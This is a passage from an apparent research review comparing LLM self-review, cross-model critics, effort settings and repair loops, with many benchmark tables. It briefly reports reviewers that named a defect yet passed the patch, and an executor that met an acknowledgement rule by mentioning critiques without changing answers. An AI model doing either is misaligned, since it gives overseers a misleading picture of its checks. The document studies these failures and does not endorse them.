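A better first diagnosis can mean fewer errors reach the second review. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two ways of finding faults in formal specifications, which are precise problem descriptions that a program can process. Repairs broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct when a language model diagnosed the faults, compared with 1.3% when a fixed procedure did.

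The fixed procedure was also more cautious on some tasks. In 2,400 planning cases, it made 104 corrections and introduced 12 new errors, while the model's self-review made 159 corrections and introduced 254 new errors. A second critic would need to catch and reverse 95 of those new errors, without undoing any corrections, just to bring self-review back to its starting accuracy.

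## What must differ: the context, the model or its ability

Song found that a self-review followed by a review from GPT-5.4 caught more errors than two self-reviews. But GPT-5.4 differed from the first reviewer in session, weights and perhaps ability. A builder who wants the same gain needs to know which difference produced it. A new session is easy to start, while another model adds false alarms of its own, and a model that reviews better might also have written a better draft.

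*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a small case in which these explanations are hard to tell apart. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed the same code change with the same prompt, and each found problems that the other missed. But only Opus could run the code, and it used 251,000 tokens while Codex used 129,000. Neither model repeated its review under the same conditions, so nobody knows how many new problems either would have found by doing so.

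### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

| What might matter | What to vary | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| The context | Same conversation or new session | The model and what it knows about the task |
| The training | The developer of the critic | The prompt, the session and the critic's ability |
| The ability | The size of the model or how long it works | The developer and, as far as possible, the training |

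Chen, Su and colleagues moved a wrong claim into a different message while keeping the model and the claim the same, which isolates the effect of context. The effect of training is harder to isolate because two models are rarely equally able.

A researcher can get around this by having two models review both their own drafts and each other's. Suppose model A catches 60% of its own errors and 80% of B's, while B catches 50% of its own and 50% of A's. Someone who saw only the reviews of B's drafts would conclude that using a different model as the critic adds 30 points. Across both authors, the critics catch an average of 65% of the other model's errors and 55% of their own, so using a different model adds only 10 points. The other 20 points come from A being the better critic, since it catches 70% of errors on average and B catches 50%. This calculation assumes that the two effects add up,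 which they may not when one author is almost always right.

Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't show that the critic is worth paying for, because it doesn't compare the critic with spending the same money on a stronger author or on several drafts.

### A new session or another model

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write the 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and plant five errors in each. Every item then went through ten kinds of review, three times each, for 900 sessions in total. Opus carried out four of the kinds. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the other six, each working both with and without the user's original request.

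Song audited the records before the final analysis and excluded 44 sessions. Thirty came from one run of self-review. The script that saved that run's results contained 92% of the findings word for word, so Song could not confirm that the findings were unedited model output. The other 14 were calls to outside models that timed out, crashed or returned unreadable output, and the original scoring had counted them as reviews with no findings.

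The table compares reviews in new sessions where every reviewer had the same prompt and saw only the finished work. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error. F1 combines recall and precision, and is high only when both are high.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author's model) | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
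| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

None of the outside models differed significantly from Opus in F1, but 30 items are too few to rule out a difference of several points. Still, being a different model gave Gemini 2.5 Flash no advantage. Its F1 was about the same as the 27.1% for Opus reviewing in the original conversation, and fell to 24.0% when Gemini also saw the request.

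Moving Opus to a new session raised its F1 by only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Including the doubtful self-review run would have increased the gain to 4.1 points, which might have looked real (p = 0.021 before correcting for multiple comparisons). The new session also lacked the request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the context.

Song's strongest result is that one fresh-context review by Opus and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. But on the 29 items without a failed session, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors (52.4%) and the mixed pair found 82 (56.6%), which is not a significant difference. Most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Opus reviews therefore seems to come from using GPT-5.4 at all, and at most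 a small part from combining two models. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

Results by type of work give some support to the idea that training matters. On tutorials, every kind of outside review, including those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a higher F1 (30.1% to 42.1%) than every kind of review by Opus (17.4% to 24.5%). Gemini 2.5 Flash is a lightweight model, so a general difference in ability can't easily explain why it did better than Opus. But on programs, the fresh-context review by Opus did best, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. Song did not test these differences for significance.

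The scoring may also have favored the outside models. The items were in Korean, and a program matched findings to planted errors partly by Korean keywords. In the first run, Opus wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-context reviews in English, so the program may have missed some of its correct findings. Opus's results also varied a lot between its three runs, in which it found 56, 37 and 29 errors. GPT-5.4 worked through an agent that could read files, though none of its findings mentioned the answer files.

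Song also checked the result on older public data, where models had looked for errors in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed recall by 0.5 points, which could be chance. Wherever recall rose, false rejections rose too, as one would expect if the new reviewer were simply stricter.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, come closer to the two-way comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each drafted programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a final program, so it was also the repairer. When a model reviewed its own drafts, this was a fresh-context review,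 although Xiang and colleagues call it self-review.

| Author | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
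| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's drafts. Claude gained nothing from its own review, and its score fell significantly, by 8.6 points, when GPT-5.5 reviewed its work.

The two same-model pairs together produced 204 correct programs out of 232, and the two mixed pairs produced 200. Each model wrote and reviewed equally often in both groups. By this measure, using a different model as the reviewer did not help in itself, and Claude was better in both roles. That would explain why GPT-5.5's drafts gained more from Claude's review than from GPT-5.5's own. The test is weak because Claude's drafts contained only ten failures, which left little room for any reviewer to show an advantage.

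GPT-5.5 corrected nearly two thirds of its own wrong drafts in a new session, without running them, so most of those errors were within its ability to find and fix. The new session may have helped, but so may the additional work. GPT-5.5 averaged 38.5 seconds per draft and Claude averaged 86.2, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done much of the checking before it submitted. Having GPT-5.5 work longer on the first draft, or write a second one from scratch, would have tested whether additional work explains the corrections.

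Some of the gains may also have little to do with finding bugs. In one inspected case, Claude fixed a program by removing formatting marks that had prevented the scoring software from reading it. In another case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for computing a running median with one that failed. The instructions always asked for a complete program, which may have encouraged such rewrites.

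Claude working alone did slightly better than the best mixed pair, at about half the cost. On these tasks, having GPT-5.5 write the draft and Claude review it makes sense only if something else requires GPT-5.5 to be the author. The pair's $0.44 would also nearly pay for two drafts by Claude, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

### More effort from the same model

A builder can also make a critic more thorough without changing its weights. Many reasoning models have an effort setting, which controls how much they think and how often they use tools before answering. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three settings on three Claude 5.5 models, listed here from largest to smallest: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

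Each model reviewed the same 90 patches to Django once at each setting. Several coding agents had written the patches, and all of them passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. Reviewers could run code and write tests but had no internet access. The table shows how many wrong patches they rejected, how many reviews of wrong patches named the actual defect (whether or not the reviewer rejected the patch), and how many correct patches they rejected.

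| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Defect named (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 18 | 23 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 29 | 33 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 30 | 36 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 19 | 25 | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 22 | 27 | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 28 | 34 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 12 | 21 | 2 | $0.002 |
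| Haiku, medium | 20 | 25 | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 27 | 33 | 4 | $0.008 |

Opus's recall rose from 33% at low effort to 55% at high effort, with the same weights and no additional false rejections. Shen and colleagues had registered this hypothesis before the reviews began, and the result clearly supported it. Haiku gained even more, while Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers who compare a hurried review by the author's model with a careful one by another model could therefore easily mistake an effect of effort for an effect of training.

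Effort also made up for much of the difference in size. Haiku at high effort rejected nearly as many wrong patches as Opus at medium effort, for about 8% of the cost, though the sample is too small to show that the two are equally good. Both rejected 22 of the same patches, while Haiku alone caught five more and Opus alone caught seven. Whether a reviewer caught an error depended far more on the patch than on the model or setting. The three models may share blind spots, or some errors may be hard for any reviewer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't include a reviewer from another developer.

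#### Naming a defect and passing the patch

Across all the settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, they described the defect that made the patch wrong but accepted it anyway. Since the reviewer had already found the problem in these cases, a builder might do better to change the instructions for the verdict, or to send every specific concern to a test, than to use a different critic. This would also bring more false alarms, and Shen and colleagues did not count how many correct patches drew similar concerns.

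Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. The reviewers had instructions to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. A language model later judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stronger test checked behavior that the original problem report did not require. Without those 32, neither Opus nor the smaller models showed a statistically clear improvement from low to high effort. No person checked these judgments or the classification of which reviews named the defect.

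Opus may also have remembered official repairs from its training, which could have affected its reviews. Given only the problem reports, it could reproduce about two thirds of the new lines in the official repairs, so it had probably seen many of them before. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could fully recall the official repair and 31% when it could recall only part of it. It may have been comparing patches with the repairs it remembered instead of checking them against the reports, although the patches in the first group may also have been harder. Using another developer's model might not help, since other developers can train on the same public code.

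A generally capable model isn't guaranteed to be a good critic either. The BOBA-Bench reviewers included leading models from several developers, and Cuadron and Gupta found that none of them could tell wrong code from right well enough to serve as the check.

### When the same critic judges different authors

The best evidence that the difference between models matters in itself comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including math, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each critic judged answers from its own model, from other models in its family and from models in other families. Critics could only accept or reject answers, so the study did not test repair.

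They measured how much filtering by the critic would help:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

This measure is the improvement a builder would get by requesting new answers until the critic accepts one, with no limit on attempts. It predicted the actual gains well in a test with up to ten attempts.

Critics improved answers most when the answers came from models in other families, and least when the answers were their own. Stronger models were more useful critics of other families' answers, but not of their own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. These results fit the lower error correlations between model families. They are hard to explain by the critic's ability alone, because the same critics did better with some models' answers than with others.

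The author models also varied in ability, however, and verifier gain depends heavily on that ability. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the author is right 60% of the time, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the author is right 90% of the time, the same critic adds only 6 points. A strong model that reviews its own work is checking a strong author, while the other families include many weaker ones. Weaker authors may also make errors that are easier to spot. Comparing only authors of equal accuracy would give a better estimate of how much family matters.

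Another reason strong models gain so little from reviewing themselves may be that they already check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues, who suggest this explanation, found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude also checks its work before the separate review.

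Critics helped most with math and logic problems, where recognizing a wrong step can be easier than finding a right one. They helped less with factual questions, where a critic needs much the same knowledge as the generator.

### The better model working alone

A strong critic can raise a weak author's accuracy without adding anything to what the strong model could do alone. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, therefore compare review with both models working by themselves. When the stronger model reviews,

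gain over the author = gap between the two models + gain over the stronger model

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's work in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the pair scored 18.1 points higher than GPT-5.5 alone. Claude alone scored 19.8 points higher than GPT-5.5, and the pair scored 1.7 points below Claude alone (19.8 − 1.7 = 18.1).

Zhang and Shrestha measured this for 48 pairs of open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on math, knowledge, code and reasoning. Each model in a pair reviewed the other's answers, which gave 96 combinations of author and reviewer. The reviewer saw the question and the author's full answer, then kept or corrected it. Review significantly beat the stronger model alone in only 9 of the 96 combinations. On average, the result was 3.1 points worse than the stronger model's own answers when the stronger model reviewed, and 1.6 points worse when the weaker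 one did.

The reviewers often got the right answer on their own but gave a wrong one after reading another model's wrong answer. In one problem, the task was to count the numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors, which are the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B left out 31 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 11 when it worked alone. As reviewer, it wrote down the correct limit, but then copied Llama's incomplete list and also answered 10.

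Reviewers often failed to correct a wrong draft even when they could solve the question alone. On questions that only the reviewer could solve alone, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. A second look doesn't by itself explain this, since reviewers that saw their own earlier answers kept over 90% of the right ones. Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer before judging the draft didn't solve the problem, and in math the reviewer often skipped that step.

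A different model can therefore lose much of its independence as soon as it reads the draft. When the two models answered separately, picking a right answer whenever either had one would have added 7.5 points to the stronger model's accuracy in the average pair. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small classifier to choose between the two answers, using signs such as the probability each model gave to its own words. The classifier beat the stronger model by 1.2 points and review by 2.7 to 4.2 points. Choosing this way cost 1.9 times as much as using the stronger model alone, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 times for review, where the critic has to read the author's whole answer.

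The classifier must be trained on questions with known answers. A simpler rule, choosing the answer with the higher average word probability, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. The experiment left out the best commercial models, and nearly all the tests ran with extended reasoning switched off. In two math tests with it switched on, review still scored about 3 points below the reviewer alone. None of the reviewers could run code, so the results don't apply to a critic that tests the draft before judging it.

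### The same budget without a critic

A loop makes more model calls than a single draft, so researchers should also compare it with an alternative that uses the extra calls in another way. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gives a rule for such comparisons. To show that a loop helps, researchers have to show that it beats an alternative that used at least as many resources. To show that it doesn't help, they can use an alternative that used no more resources than the loop. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude working alone meets this second condition against the mixed pair, because it cost less and solved slightly more.

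Counting calls can understate what a multi-agent system costs, since agents also have to read one another's messages. For a debate in which every agent reads the others' latest answers, the number of single answers that would use the same number of tokens is

k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the share of a single call's tokens that belong to the answer rather than the question. Five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls. If questions and answers are equally long, r is one half and the debate uses as many tokens as 20 single calls. Song matched the number of reviews but not the number of tokens, so a similar difference may affect that comparison.

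Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to nine published studies of multi-agent systems, many of which used debate instead of a critic and a repairer. The multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against a baseline that drew several answers. In one of the studies, for example, five-agent debates were right 71.5% of the time on average, 4.5 points better than a single answer. But a majority vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion made the result worse.

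Two other experiments found no advantage for a team over a single agent with equal resources. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of planner, executor and critic. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 0.015 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be chance. With two to three times the computation, the team only tied with the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and several kinds of team equal thinking budgets on questions that require combining several facts. The single agents did as well as the teams or better.

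A critic could still be useful despite these results, and *PACE* helps explain when one might be worth adding. If every agent has the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add more. It can still help by giving the models more time to work or by bringing in what another model learned in training, but a longer first attempt or a vote might do that with less compute. A critic can add new evidence if it has run the program or read a file the generator never saw.

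Repair compares better with fresh attempts on an equal budget when error messages guide it. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) had four models either repair a failed program using the error message or write fresh programs, with up to five attempts either way. For the three stronger models, repair solved at least as many problems as fresh attempts. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved more with fresh attempts, 79.9% against 76.8%. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The fresh attempts also used a setting that makes answers more varied, so the error message was not the only difference. But the same model wrote and repaired each program, so repair can compete with fresh attempts without a second model when the repairer gets outside information such as an error message.

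## Who should make the repair, and whether critiques are followed

A critique, like an error message, helps only if the repairer acts on it. After a critic objects to a draft, the author, the critic, or a third model or person can revise it.

In the weather-station example, the author has the reasoning behind adding up the readings first, and what the user said about days when the sensor was off. The critic has the input that makes the function crash. A third party starts with none of this information, but it has no draft or objection of its own to favor, so it may be better placed to judge whether the critic is right.

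### The argument for each repairer

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) shows how well an agent can repair its own programs once it is prompted to look for faults. Codex wrote programs for three tasks, including the video game Seaquest. The researchers then changed the conditions so that some programs failed, and called Codex back without telling it what had changed. It repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that the programs' own checks had missed, and all 92 such failures in the other two tasks. Giving it a report of what went wrong made no difference. However, no other agent attempted the same repairs, so Codex may have succeeded through general ability rather than knowledge of its own work.

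A critic that makes the repair itself doesn't have to explain the flaw to another agent, but explaining it may still help. *CriticGen* (2026) trained a small model to score an answer, give a reason, suggest a change and then rewrite the answer. The rewrite improved the answer in 73.5% of cases. That figure fell to 60.5% when the training left out the reasons, and to 62.4% when it covered only the rewriting. The risk is that nobody checks a mistaken rejection before the critic changes the work, as when GPT-5.5 rewrote correct programs by Claude in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues.

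A repairer separate from the generator and the critic can reject a bad critique, and it did not write the draft. However, it has the most to read and the least background of the three, and it adds another handover where details can get lost.

The choice of repairer also affects whether a critique is followed. A critic that edits the work always acts on its own critique, while an author or a third party can decline to. Declining protects the work from a mistaken critique, but it leaves the problem unfixed if the critique is right.

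### A precise reviewer that changed few answers

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organizing review on 4,181 competition math problems. In the first, a planner broke down the problem, an executor wrote the answer, and a reviewer approved it or sent it back. In the second, three peers discussed a shared answer, and all three had to approve it before submission. Every agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b. An evaluator with the answer key told each system when a submission was wrong and let it try again.

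| | Planner, executor and reviewer | Three peers |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Correct critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct critiques after which the answer was right | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False alarms after which the right answer stayed | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Tokens per problem | 400,000 | 616,000 |

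The dedicated reviewer's objections were correct more often, but the executor left its answer unchanged after two thirds of the correct critiques. In one case, the reviewer wrote a corrected answer, and the system still submitted the old one.

Part of this gap follows from the experiment's rules, which let any of the three peers revise the shared answer but let the reviewer only advise the executor. The experiment therefore partly compares critics that can make the repair with a critic that can't.

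The executor repaired fewer errors than the peers partly because it changed its answer less often, and partly because its new answers were less likely to be right. When it changed its answer after a correct critique, the new answer was right about 15% of the time (5.1 ÷ 33.6), compared with about 31% for the peers. If it had changed its answer as often as the peers and succeeded at the same 15% rate, it would have repaired about 14% of these errors, half as many as the peers did.

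Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of making the executor more responsive to critiques. One was to require it to acknowledge each critique, which lowered uptake to 17.5% and the share of problems solved to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy the instruction by mentioning the critique without changing its answer.

Placing the critique directly in the executor's working context worked better, solving 86.3% of problems. The researchers took this as a sign that more direct feedback improves uptake. But uptake in this version was 22.7%, higher than with forced acknowledgement and lower than the original design's 33.6%. The small gain over the original design must therefore have come from something other than more frequent changes.

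Agents that act on more correct critiques don't always solve more problems. In a smaller test on 835 problems with Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, the peers again acted on far more of the correct critiques than the planner, executor and reviewer did (74.2% against 9.2%), but they solved fewer of the problems (58.7% against 65.6%).

### One set of solutions and three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the outcome of every rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers once each and got 52 right. Three reviewers judged the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the solution and the critique and could revise once.

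One reviewer was Gemini itself. Tanveer calls this self-review, but each review was a fresh-context review, made in a separate call that included only the problem and the end of the solution. The other reviewers were gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open model from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems.

| | Gemini (the author's model) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
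| Final accuracy (52% without review) | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Recall | 85% (41 of 48) | 56% (27 of 48) | 4% (2 of 48) |
| False rejections | 35% (18 of 52) | 2% (1 of 52) | 0 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answers replaced by other wrong ones | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected answers that stayed the same | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

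The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer is statistically significant, and the 6-point gain with Gemini is not. But the final accuracies, 64% and 58%, don't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the cross-model reviewer produced better results. It does show that the two reviewers rejected different answers, since Gemini wrongly rejected 17 correct solutions that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and gpt-oss-20b never rejected a correct solution that Gemini accepted.

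Gemini's review rejected 18 correct solutions, but only three became wrong because the author gave the same answer again in the other 15. In one of the three, the review rejected a correct count of 17 on the spurious geometric grounds that some circles must coincide, and the author changed it to 7. If the author had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have dropped to 43%.

Tanveer concludes that an unresponsive author can make a bad reviewer look safe. The same figures support leaving the repair to the author. Of the answers the reviewer rejected, the author kept 15 of the 18 right ones but only 9 of the 41 wrong ones, so mistaken critiques had much less effect than justified ones. That difference would disappear if the critic replaced the answers itself. But the author may not have used the critiques at all. If it solved the problem again each time, it would still repeat a larger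 share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

The protection is also incomplete, because by the break-even condition, a review with Gemini's rates would lower the accuracy of any author that is right more than about 76% of the time.

The experiment gives only limited evidence about gpt-oss-20b. A usage limit cut off 16% of its reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances. With complete reviews, its recall might have been higher than 56%, but it might also have made more than the one false rejection recorded. Tanveer didn't test gpt-oss-20b as an author, so it might have scored as well alone as the pair did. The results also come from one run with one author model.

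### When the new answer is wrong too

Following a critique doesn't guarantee a correct repair. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tested five models on math and science questions, either in debates among three copies of a model or with one model reviewing its own answer. When models changed their answers, 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong across the 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method that had enough data.

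Nilayam and colleagues count an error as detected whenever the answer changes, whether or not the model found a fault. A model might make a mistake when solving the problem again, or simply rewrite 12π as 37.7. The models ran without extended reasoning, which the researchers switched off in Gemini to match the others. Models that reason at length may do better.

The 53% to 94% also includes right answers that became wrong. The paper puts these at under 2% of all changes, but its totals for one case suggest far more. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 126 of them over three runs. Of the new answers, 43 were right and 83 were wrong. Accuracy fell by 2 points, or about 12 answers. For it to fall that much despite the 43 corrections, roughly 55 right answers must have become wrong. In the other 28 or so cases, one wrong answer replaced another.

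By this estimate, GPT-4.1 corrected about 43 of the 71 wrong answers it changed, or 61%. Its main problem was changing right answers. A better repairer would not have solved that, but a critic that rejected fewer right answers might have.

Miscorrections, by contrast, don't lower accuracy. In debates on problems from the AIME, an American math competition, 84% of the answers GPT-4.1 switched to were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. This is evidence against the paper's prediction that extra agents or rounds can't help when most changes lead to wrong answers.

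Models also differ greatly in how readily they change an answer. In debates on hard math problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer 9.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.3%, although both started with similar accuracy. The choice of repairer therefore affects how often critiques are followed.

#### Telling a model that it is wrong

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) used the answer key as the critic to remove the critic's mistakes from the experiment. Five models answered 709 questions, each of which required choosing which of four explanations matched a given answer to a math problem. The models were told only whether their choices were right or wrong, and then answered again.

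A model that ruled out its wrong first choice and guessed among the other three options would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 37.2%. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, about the same as guessing, while Mistral Large (17.1%) and Llama-3.1-405B (16.8%) did much worse.

A model can score below chance without reasoning worse than a coin toss. It may have repeated its first answer despite the verdict, or the remaining questions may have had a second tempting wrong option. The recovery rate doesn't separate these explanations, so it combines whether a model follows the critique with how well it can repair an answer.

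The verdict still helped, mostly because it kept the models from changing right answers. They kept at least 97% of them, and overall accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they reviewed their answers without a verdict. Without one, they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some sense of where their errors were, but their accuracy barely changed.

#### Adding the location of the error

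A critique usually contains more than a verdict, but the additional detail can mislead. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to find the faulty step in their own wrong solutions to school math problems, then gave them that location as a hint. GPT-3.5 had corrected 26.8% of its errors without the hint and corrected 15.5% with it. Claude 3 Haiku went from 29.1% to 12.8%. (Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, which could be chance.)

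The hints probably failed because the models often pointed to the wrong step. Tyen and others, whom Tanveer cites, found that models reliably correct mistakes when told where the mistakes are.

Li also found that recognizing errors and correcting them are largely separate abilities. GPT-3.5 recognized 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong and Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10.1%, yet the two models corrected similar shares of their wrong solutions.

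### Better critiques for the same repairer

If repairs fail because the critique is poor, a better critique should help even when the repairer stays the same. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested this on programming problems in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* A model wrote a program. If the program failed its tests, a feedback model read the error message and explained the fault, and the original model wrote a repair.

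Replacing a weak model's explanations with a stronger model's improved the results in every pairing tested. For example, GPT-3.5 repaired more of its programs when GPT-4 explained the faults. When it used its own explanations, it did little better on the harder problem set than it would have by writing the same number of new programs.

The researchers then had 16 programmers explain the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had written, with two people working on each program. GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each of their explanations and 25 from each of its own.

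| Difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed, people's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4 wrote the repairs in both columns, so many of its failures came from poor diagnosis rather than an inability to write the correct code. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the people's 80. People also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

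On the competition problems, though, about 85% of the repairs failed even when a person wrote the explanation. Some of those explanations may have been wrong, but GPT-4's ability probably also limited the results.

Olausson and colleagues' experiment shows the value of a better critic, but not whether the critic should make the repair itself or return its findings to the model that wrote the code, because they did not have the stronger model or the programmers write the repair. The models they tested are also old. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* found that repair from error messages helped all seven of the 2024 and 2025 models it tested, and suggests that newer models understand such messages better.

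Diagnosis still helps some current models. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents design algorithms that break large optimization problems into smaller ones. Across the models and problems tested, 119 first attempts failed. Retrying with the failed program and a diagnosis of the fault solved 94 of these, while starting over solved 67. The diagnosis was most useful when the feedback identified the defect. After the judge rejected an agent's method, the next attempt used an acceptable one in 42 of 44 cases with a diagnosis and in 40 of 101 without one.

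The benefit of diagnoses varied by model. Within three attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 78 of 81 problems with diagnoses and 61 without, while GPT-6 Luna solved 75 with them and 76 without. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were solutions that fell short of the required quality but had no specific defect to include in the feedback.

### Repairs by someone other than the author

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) recorded which agent introduced or corrected each error. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor gave its own answer after seeing the plan, and a critic gave the final answer. Both the executor and the critic could repair earlier work. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model filled these roles in eight arrangements.

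| Model | Repaired, as executor | Spoiled, as executor | Repaired, as critic | Spoiled, as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Barrak concludes that Claude is the best executor and that GPT-4o is the critic with the most potential to help, at some risk. But these percentages are shares of all cases on AGIEval, one of the three benchmarks, including cases where there was nothing to repair, so they are not correction and corruption rates. We can infer this because each percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 789 or 526, the AGIEval totals.

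A model that follows a weak planner has more errors to repair. On AGIEval, 40.5% of GPT-4o's plans were wrong, compared with 13.4% of Claude's and 7.4% of Gemini's. Assuming each planner's error rate was similar across arrangements, Claude as executor corrected roughly half of the wrong plans it received, Gemini about one in seven, and GPT-4o fewer than one in ten.

Most of the wrong plans that Claude received came from GPT-4o, while most of those that GPT-4o received were its own. Claude's better results could mean that models repair other models' errors more easily than their own, or that Claude was better at these questions. The arrangements don't show which explanation is right.

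Assigning roles by these rates didn't produce a better system on AGIEval. Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That combination scored 92.4%, the same as Gemini alone, while Gemini in all three roles scored 93.5%.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues also had models revise one another's answers. On the questions about math explanations, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five, improved most of the others' work. Models tended to move answers toward what they would have written themselves, which helps when the model that wrote the original answer is weaker than the reviser and hurts otherwise.

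#### When the repairer starts from someone else's code

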